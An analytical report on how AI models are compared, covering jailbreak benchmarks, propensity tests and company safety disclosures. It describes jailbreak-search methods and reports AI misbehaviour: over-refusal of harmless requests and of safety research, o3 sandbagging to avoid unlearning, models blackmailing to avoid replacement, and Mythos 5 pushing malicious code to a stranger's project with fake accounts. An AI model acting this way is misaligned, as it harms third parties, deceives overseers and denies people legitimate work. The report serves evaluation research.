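Experiments usually last an hour or less, and surveys depend on respondents' memory. Data from ordinary use can address some of these limitations, but developers hold most of it.

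| Evidence | What it adds | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What people ask for, and how often they rephrase a request or abandon it | The developer for all its users; an employer or volunteers for their own use |
| Retention | Whether people are still using the product weeks or months later | The developer exactly; outsiders roughly, through surveys that follow the same people |
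| Response times | How long people wait | Anyone with an account |
| Outages | How often the product is unavailable | Anyone who sends regular test requests; only the developer knows how many users each outage affected |
| Accessibility tests | Whether people with disabilities can use the product | Anyone with an account, ideally with disabled participants |

Each developer can count its own users' messages exactly, but outsiders have to ask people how much they use chatbots. A survey by Epoch AI asks people to estimate the total number of messages they sent in the past week across all the services they use.

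Developers publish some data on how people use their models. Fortune (2025) reports that businesses connecting their own software to Claude delegated 77% of tasks to it entirely, compared with roughly half on Anthropic's chat website. These figures are poor evidence of usability. Businesses often connect their software to a model to automate work, so the higher figure doesn't mean they find Claude easier to use.

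Usage logs are ambiguous without some record of what the user wanted. A person who leaves after one answer may have solved the problem or given up, and a long conversation may reflect interest or repeated failure. Developers could resolve some of this ambiguity by asking a random sample of users afterwards whether they had finished their task, and by checking some of the results. To allow comparisons between companies, developers would need to use the same questions and definitions and let an independent researcher see the data.

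Retention has similar problems. If 70% of developer A's new users still use its product after three months and only 50% of developer B's do, A's product may be more useful, or its users may have paid for a year in advance or have an employer that allows no alternative. The comparison is more informative among people who pay monthly and are free to switch.

Response times are much easier to check independently. *Claude AI vs ChatGPT & Gemini* (2026) timed three chatbots on 25 kinds of work. On average, ChatGPT was 9% faster than Claude and Gemini was 12% faster, but Gemini sometimes slowed sharply on translation and long prompts. The models tested are now out of date. A current test should report the slowest responses as well as the average, and run at different times of day on both free and paid accounts. Speed also matters less than the number of attempts. If chatbot A takes 10 seconds per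 answer and people need two attempts on average, they wait longer than with chatbot B, which takes 15 seconds and usually succeeds the first time.

Accessibility tests check, for example, whether a blind person can use the product with a screen reader, or whether someone who can't use a mouse can reach every button from the keyboard. Automatic checks find some faults, such as unlabelled buttons, but may miss others, such as a screen reader that keeps interrupting itself as new words appear in an answer. Researchers should report these results separately, because if 1% of participants are blind and none of them can use the product, the overall success rate falls by at most one percentage point.

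## Tests of safeguards against misuse

Testers measure how well a model resists misuse by sending it harmful requests, with or without an attempt to get around its safeguards, and counting how often it helps. User experiments reveal little about this because their participants normally want to finish an honest task.

### Two kinds of error

A safeguard can fail by letting the model help with a harmful request or by making it refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes 450 prompts that test for both errors by pairing harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. The lab marks this test as saturated, so it no longer helps much in comparing the best models.

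A ranking that counts only refusals of harmful requests has an absurd winner. Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average, equal weights | Average, refusals weighted 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 75 |
| Model A | 98% | 80% | 89 | 93.5 |
| Model B | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91.3 |

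The useless model ranks first on refusals alone and last on either average. But of the two serious competitors, A ranks above B only if refusals carry more than about 65% of the weight.

The number of harmful requests in real use matters too. Suppose 100,000 requests touch on dangerous subjects, and 1,000 of them come from people who mean harm. A would help 20 of those people and refuse 19,800 harmless requests. B would help 100 and refuse 4,950. A would therefore give 80 fewer harmful answers than B but refuse 14,850 more harmless requests, or about 186 for each harmful answer prevented. Those extra refusals are justified if the harmful answers would help somebody make a nerve agent, but not if they would only help somebody pick a lock.

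### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusing harmful requests gets more weight because the harms are severe. The index combines four public tests (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) with the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up against common attack methods.

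The first version of the Artificial Analysis test covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis leaves malicious use of tools and non-consensual sexual imagery for later versions. The test deliberately omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgment. It also omits data privacy, where the right answer depends on context, so a high score is not evidence that a model will protect a customer's personal data.

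Restricting the index to clear-cut harms makes grading easier, but it leaves out many requests where developers face difficult choices. Such requests are common in chemistry, because the same answer can help a researcher or a poisoner. Scale AI and a US government centre built a benchmark for these cases, and Sehwag (2026) notes in *Introducing DualChem* that any safeguard would have to be balanced against blocking beneficial uses. Two models with the same score on the Safety Index could differ greatly in how useful they are to a chemist.

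The index came out alongside a list of risks that Artificial Analysis developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from more than twenty other organisations, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Scale AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are not among them. The partners helped to identify which harms were of most concern, and several of them, including Nvidia and Microsoft, develop models. That is a reason to publish how the choice of harms affects the ranking, though it doesn't mean that the partners skewed the index in their favour.

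### Hosted models with filters, open-weight models without

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own servers, where any filters the developer runs can block a request before the model answers. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters. It says this approach simulates how a motivated attacker could use each model.

The rule is a sensible way to measure danger to the public, because someone who downloads a model can leave out any filter its developer recommends, whereas a user of a hosted model can't switch off the developer's filters. If anything, the test understates the danger of open-weight models, because an attacker can also alter the model itself, while the testers presumably leave it unchanged.

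The rule is less fair as a comparison of the models themselves, since it compares a model with filters to one without. Suppose a proprietary model refuses 85% of harmful requests and its developer's filter blocks four-fifths of the rest, for a score of 97%. An open-weight model that refuses 90% without a filter ranks well below it, but would score 98% with an equally good filter. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company or an employer that has added filters, so the score may understate the safety of the product they use.

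A government worried about determined attackers should compare systems in the form attackers can obtain them, as the index does. A bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters needs results with those filters on. To compare how well developers train their models to refuse, testers would need to test every model without filters, which requires the developer's cooperation if the model is proprietary. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by distinguishing refusals by the API (the developer's interface for other software) from refusals by the model.

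### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four developers' flagship models in July on 360 harmful requests, split equally among chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half the requests stated their harmful purpose, and the other half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed.

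The team assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a collection of known techniques, and an experienced tester put together 500 more by hand. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests in each of the five domains, and went on in a domain if it worked on at least half of them.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain, again with a pass mark of half.
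3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
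| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The gap between the top two models and the others is far too large to be due to chance. The dollar figures are less reliable. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also warns that they measure how hard an attack is to find rather than what anyone would pay for it. They probably also depend on what each developer charges for its model, so raising prices could make a model look safer. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

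Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could be up to about 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so hundreds of thousands of combinations could still work. The team also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that mentions work on GPT-5, Davies reported that testers had eventually broken every frontier model they examined, although doing so had become much harder.

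The leaderboard counts failures to block harmful requests but not the blocking of harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. It therefore ignores the harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers divert to Claude Opus 4.8. That older model may also have written some of the answers that FAR.AI graded as Fable 5's. When FAR.AI tested Opus 4.8 separately, it found no universal jailbreaks, the same result as for Fable 5.

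### Mistakes by the graders

An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers in FAR.AI's test for compliance with the request, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content they contained. To check the grading, Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers from earlier runs. The automatic graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

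The missed successes make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. To pass, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. The leaderboard therefore probably understates the number of universal jailbreaks.

The graders missed about the same share of real successes for Grok and Gemini (23.0% and 24.7%), so these errors do not explain why Grok did worse. The share is unknown for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because the 100 answers checked from each contained no confirmed successes. People had at first marked five of the OpenAI model's answers as successes, all of which the graders had missed, but reviewers reversed all five when they rechecked them without seeing the earlier verdicts. The reviewers rechecked only the answers on which people and graders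 had disagreed, so the final error rates could be somewhat too low.

### The chance of a break per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains reports on 78 models. Some of the reports also cover harmful conduct that the user did not ask for. Its two tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models each and give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The firm keeps the test items private.

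If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last two columns apply this formula to the published chemical scores.

| November 2026 | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 10 attempts | Chemical, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 2.9% | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
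| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 6.2% | 5.7% | 44% | Over 99% |

On a single attempt, the chemical safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon fail four times as often as those of GPT-6.2 Astra. If someone tries 100 times, at least one attempt is likely to get past Astra's safeguards and almost certain to get past Neon's. This comparison assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures, and a developer may notice them and close their accounts.

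Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In one held in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Only 1,179 participants ever succeeded, so the average combines skilled attackers with many people who never broke a model. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, because the contest used different tasks and attackers.

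Gray Swan advertises that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind trust its technology, and says that all leading developers use it to evaluate their flagship models. It therefore has some reason not to embarrass these customers. Developers that use its tools before release might also be better prepared for its public tests than others. The tracker has a published independence policy, but readers comparing developers would also want to know which are customers and what they buy.

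### Comparing the orders

FAR.AI and Gray Swan both put OpenAI ahead of Google, but the gap is at least fiftyfold in FAR.AI's costs and only two- to fourfold in Gray Swan's rates. Some of this difference may reflect progress by Google, since FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gray Swan tested Gemini 4 Neon. But the two measures would probably show different gaps even for the same models.

Suppose 1,000 attacks have an average success rate of 1.4% against each of two models. Against the first, 14 attacks always work and the rest never do. Against the second, every attack works 1.4% of the time. Gray Swan's measure gives both models the same score, while FAR.AI's method finds 14 universal jailbreaks in the first and none in the second. FAR.AI's count is more informative about an attacker who needs a method that keeps working to get detailed help with a long project. Gray Swan's rate better indicates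 how often a casual attempt succeeds.

The Safety Index could rank developers differently from FAR.AI and Gray Swan because it also penalises refusals of harmless requests. A developer that made its filters more cautious could rise in those two rankings but fall on the index.

The ranking can disappear when a test sets a lower bar for success. In the same week that FAR.AI published its results, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each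 chatbot produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, because a system can resist every reusable attack in a large collection and still give one dangerous answer to someone who keeps trying. The GAO results can't be used to rank the products, because each product was tested in only one of two scenarios and the agency's summary identifies products by letter instead of name.

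### Effort and fixes

Attack effort can change a score more than the choice of model does. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert ones. For Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%. Comparing the random result for Grok with the expert result for Gemini would wrongly suggest that Grok was much safer. Testers should therefore report results for every model at the same several levels of effort.

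Safeguards can also change soon after a test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a weakness once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, sent the four developers its full findings before publication, so some of the weaknesses behind the July ranking may have been fixed by the time people read it.

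Not every developer fixes publicly known weaknesses. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and that the model still had a publicly known weakness from its predecessor. Even when the developer of an open-weight model releases a fix, it doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

A fix may block one attack but leave similar attacks working. To detect this, testers should repeat the old attacks after a fix and add new ones of the same kind, since a model with a narrow fix will resist only the old ones.

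### The weakest available model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that a person refused by one model will probably try others, so public safety depends greatly on the model with the weakest safeguards. The same reasoning applies to a single company's models. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did slightly worse than Astra on both of Gray Swan's misuse tests, so Sol's scores are the better measure of what OpenAI's safeguards prevent.

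The weakest model can also differ by type of harm. Timm and colleagues found that expert attackers produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. If both models are available, an attacker can use Grok 4.3 for biology and Grok 4.5 for everything else, so xAI's protection in each domain is only as good as that of the weaker model.

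A weak safeguard does less damage if the model can give an attacker little useful help. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate or would help an attacker. In the laboratory trial with novices, even models without their usual classifiers gave at most modest help. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks they cover and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). With such grades, a tester could rate one jailbreak that reliably gives expert help with a weapon as worse than a hundred that give only textbook information.

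## Tests of how models behave under pressure

A model can cause harm even when its user means no harm, for example by claiming to have finished a job it couldn't do or by attacking a system outside its task. Propensity tests measure how often models act this way. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says this is significantly harder than measuring capability, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance.

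### How a propensity test works

The tester writes a scenario in which misbehaving would help the model reach its goal, runs it many times, and has a person or another model grade each run. OpenAI (2025) describes 13 such scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that using it would produce a much better outcome. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the grader checks whether it falsely reports success. In a third, the model must rewrite the code for an evaluation, but would lose its research funding if the result were high, and the grader looks for deliberate bugs.

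OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model and averaged the rates of misbehavior. The rates varied so much between scenarios that a few outliers could dominate the average, so OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never misbehaved. As with capability benchmarks, adding scenarios would solve this problem, but running the same ones more times would not.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research. A model can't sabotage work it refuses to do, so a low sabotage rate for a model that often refuses is weak evidence of how it would behave if it accepted the task.

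### Rates in tests and in ordinary use

The rate of misconduct in ordinary use depends on how often each kind of situation comes up:

rate in use = Σ f(s) × r(s), summing over situations s

Here f(s) is the share of tasks that involve situation s, and r(s) is how often the model misbehaves in it. A propensity test estimates r(s) for a few situations the tester chose because they are difficult, but it does not measure f(s).

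Which of two models ranks as safer can depend on how a test weights its scenarios. Suppose model A misbehaves in 4% of impossible coding tasks and 60% of scenarios where it could prevent its own replacement, while model B misbehaves in 8% and 10%. If the test weights the two scenarios equally, A misbehaves 32% of the time and B 9%. But if one in a hundred tasks people set is an impossible coding task, and one in a million gives the model a chance to prevent its replacement, A misbehaves about 400 times per million tasks and B about 800. Someone might still worry more about A, because the rare failure could do far more damage.

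Some scenarios also have a purpose other than measurement. In an Anthropic experiment, models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Such a scenario can show that a behavior is possible, but how often the behavior occurs in it is a poor basis for choosing between two companies' assistants.

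### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results at the same time in August. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public interface and usually left their reasoning on.

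| OpenAI's tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Obeying the system prompt when a user contradicts it | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini scored higher than the Claude models |
| Answering factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered far more and made more errors |
| Avoiding deception and sabotage in the 13 scenarios | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly |

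Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. According to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 did better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 in most respects. So each company published results in which a competitor's model beat its own, which makes it less likely that either simply chose flattering tests.

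The results don't give a single ranking of the models, because some models refuse to answer much more often than others. OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on a set of short factual questions, but the Claude models answered much less often. Suppose that half of each model's answers are right, and that Claude refuses 70 of 100 questions and o3 refuses 10. Claude then gives 15 right and 15 wrong answers, and o3 gives 45 of each. Claude is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, and o3 is better if it does less. With web access, the models did so well on these questions that the test became almost trivial.

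OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison, because it knew its own models much better and had different access to them. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic stressed that the settings were simulated and high-stakes, unlike ordinary use, and that designing scenarios involves many choices.

In one test, the model acts as a maths tutor and must not give away the answer. OpenAI compared all the models using only the system prompt, although its own models also accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacked. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Excluding these results made the comparison of models fairer, but it understated how well a business could control OpenAI's models in practice.

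A tester could also put either model ahead by using more prompts of the kind it resists better. Sonnet 4 was better at resisting appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a claim to be helping a blind student, while o3 was better at resisting claims that the tutoring rules had changed.

These scores are out of date. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when it published them, and both companies have replaced their models several times since. The companies do not appear to have published a second exchange.

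### Prompts found on one company's models

For the test of conflicting instructions, people searched for sequences of messages that made particular OpenAI models disobey the system prompt. OpenAI then replayed those messages to every model. It acknowledged that the test may miss weaknesses in other models.

Testing two models on prompts chosen because one of them failed can heavily bias the comparison against that model. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail on 100 of 1,000 possible prompts, including 40 that both fail on. If testers collect the prompts that A fails on and run both models on them, A fails on all 100 and B on 40. If they collect B's failures instead, the result is reversed.

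This selection should have made OpenAI's models look worse, so the Claude models' small lead over o3 is weak evidence that they were better. The bias can also favor the developer that supplies the prompts, because it may have used them for months and trained its newer models to resist them, while a competitor's models are tested on them for the first time. The 13 scenarios have the same problem, since OpenAI and Apollo developed almost all of them against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI nevertheless found almost no difference between its own models and the Claude models on these scenarios.

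### Graders that misread a polite refusal

A model grader's mistakes can affect one developer's scores more than another's. OpenAI tested jailbreaks on 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and had a model grade how harmful the answers were. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap.

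In one of these cases, a landlord who disliked families and disabled people asked for a professional way to turn them down. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants lawfully and apply the same criteria to everyone. The grader tended to miss refusals that redirected the user instead of saying no, and the Claude models gave more of them.

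Even a correct grader can penalise good judgment if the rule it applies is too simple. In another test, the system prompt told the models to speak only in poems, and a user then described what seemed to be a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave clear medical advice. They all failed under the test's rule, but OpenAI rightly regarded their responses as successes.

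Testers can correct for grader errors if people check a sample of each model's runs. If the grader catches a share s of real misconduct and wrongly flags a share w of good conduct, then

true rate = (observed rate − w) / (s − w)

Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 10% of runs, and the grader catches 80% of those runs. If it also wrongly flags 5% of A's good runs and 15% of B's, it will report misbehavior rates of 12.5% for A and 21.5% for B. The formula corrects both rates to 10%, but only if the testers estimate w separately for each model. Using the average w, 10%, for both models would widen the false gap from 9 points to about 13.

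### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that someone is testing it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) compares this problem to *King Lear*, in which the king asks his daughters how much they love him when they know their inheritance depends on the answer. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if a good result would conflict with some objective.

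OpenAI's 2025 tests produced an example of sandbagging. The prompt led o3 to believe that a high score would result in unlearning, the removal of some of its knowledge. In its reasoning, o3 planned to answer only half of the questions correctly and chose which ones to get wrong.

Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a similar situation, where high scores might trigger unlearning or block the model's release. OpenAI reports in its playbook on outside evaluations that the model scored 100% on two versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on a related task. But in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% in the counterfactual condition, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised an alignment test.

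GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of recognising the test in 52% of samples, but it also answered correctly in almost all of the other 48%, which makes the result more reassuring. The main doubt is whether it sometimes recognised the test without mentioning this in its reasoning.

Awareness is a bigger problem for comparisons, because it may differ between developers. If a model recognises the test in a share a of runs, the observed rate of misconduct is

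a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose two developers' models, A and B, both misbehave in 2% of runs when they recognise the test and 20% when they don't. If A recognises the test in 10% of runs and B in 80%, the observed misbehaviour rates are 18.2% for A and 5.6% for B. B looks about three times safer, although both models would misbehave at the same rate in situations that neither took for a test.

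Comparing only the runs without signs of awareness would remove the gap in this example. In practice, these runs may come mostly from the more convincing scenarios, which could tempt models more or less than the others. Testers should therefore compare models within the same scenarios, but they will have too few runs to do this if a model nearly always recognises the test.

### The study of Claude Mythos 5

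A UK AISI test in July 2026 gave a rare view of how models behave outside a simulation. The institute was measuring the hacking ability of agents that had internet access, with some safety filters turned off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The institute found no resulting harm.

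In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the worst case for the institute. They summarised the model's work up to just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let several models continue from the edited summary on a simulated internet, and separately asked the same models whether an attack would harm anyone.

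With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually described an attack as harmful and outside its task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently continued in situations where they answered, when asked, that real people would be harmed, but Opus 5.5 never did. A questionnaire about ethics would therefore have been a poor guide to what most of these models did during a task.

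The replays have a similar weakness to OpenAI's replayed prompts. All the models started from Mythos 5's work, so the test shows only whether they would continue its attack, not whether they would have started one. Järviniemi and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment, which gave eight models 100 new simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts.

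| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
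| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. It mostly stopped when an attack looked impractical, and might have gone further if the attack had been easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs.

These figures don't clearly rank the developers. The simple average is about 14% for Anthropic's five models and 13% for OpenAI's three. Anthropic does worse if we compare each company's worst model, and much better if we compare Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Astra.

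That last gap could be exaggerated by the models' awareness that the scenarios were artificial. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, so they may have behaved better as a result. Mythos 5 did this in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the run, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

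XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both could be right, and the published rates aren't enough to separate the two effects. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the original conduct severe.

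Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding runs in which a model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 often called the real maintainer simulated for bad reasons, such as finding a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers have. They also cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. If a model can mistake real work for a simulation, its behavior in simulations is relevant to real work.

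### A fairer comparison

A neutral party should write the scenarios, or each developer should supply an equal number. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, running both models on the 100 prompts that A failed and the 100 that B failed would give each model 140 failures, correctly showing that they are equal. This comparison is fair only if people searched equally hard for both sets. Testers should report the results for each set separately to show whether either model does better on its own developer's scenarios.

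The settings should be realistic enough that models seldom recognise them as tests, but the July test shows the danger of using the real internet. Copies of real projects on an isolated network are a reasonable compromise. Testers can ask each model afterwards what it thought the task was for, and rewrite the scenarios that models recognised as tests. They should also run a version of each scenario without the temptation, to see how often the model makes the same mistake through incompetence.

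Several grader models from different developers should mark each run with the tested model's identity hidden, and people should check some of the passes and failures for every model. In the UK institute's study, Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations, classified the results and was also one of the eight models tested. Nothing in the results suggests that it favoured Anthropic, but grading the same runs again with an OpenAI or Google model would be an easy way to check.

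Every developer should also give testers its models' full reasoning, which the institute had for all eight models. If a company withheld it, its models would seem to recognise tests rarely. With the full reasoning, testers can publish how often models recognise tests alongside how often they misbehave, with separate figures for models that suspect an alignment test and models that think their surroundings are fake.

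As with the novices in the laboratory, distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% rate takes about 430 independent results per model. If testers run each scenario five times and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they need about 260 different scenarios, more than twice as many as the UK institute used.

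## Company disclosures and expert-graded safety indexes

Developers run many of the safety tests on their own models, and outsiders learn about these tests mainly from documents the developers choose to publish. Several organisations grade companies largely on these documents. A company can earn a good grade by behaving well, disclosing more or writing better policies, but people often cite the grades as evidence that one company is safer than another.

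### What developers publish

A system card, also called a model card or model report, describes the tests a developer ran on a new model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from future models. A behaviour specification explains how the developer wants its models to act in a wide range of situations.

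A system card provides evidence about one model at one date, and a framework sets out what the company promises to do with later models. Outsiders can test a model against its developer's behaviour specification by writing requests that the specification covers and counting how often the model departs from it. The resulting rates are a poor way to rank companies whose specifications differ, because a model that follows a strict specification 95% of the time may behave better than one that follows a lax specification 99% of the time.

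The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only one of nine companies to publish both a behaviour specification and its system prompts. OpenAI published a specification, xAI published some system prompts, and the other six published neither.

### Three system cards and one reporting standard

STREAM is a checklist of what a reader needs to know to judge a test of a model's chemical or biological knowledge. This includes, for example, how many questions the test had, which version of the model was tested, how well human experts did and how certain the result is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and all three came out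 before STREAM did.

Reed and colleagues had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. For most of the tests, two of them judged separately before all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but reports on individual tests met fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. These counts compare only the reports, so Google may have tested its model just as carefully and written less about it.

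Missing details can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The experts took a harder version of one test, so the comparison somewhat favors the model.

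In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which OpenAI ran in a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden a real improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

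All three companies used some version of this virology test, but readers could not easily compare the results. Google gave confidence intervals but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but left out confidence intervals.

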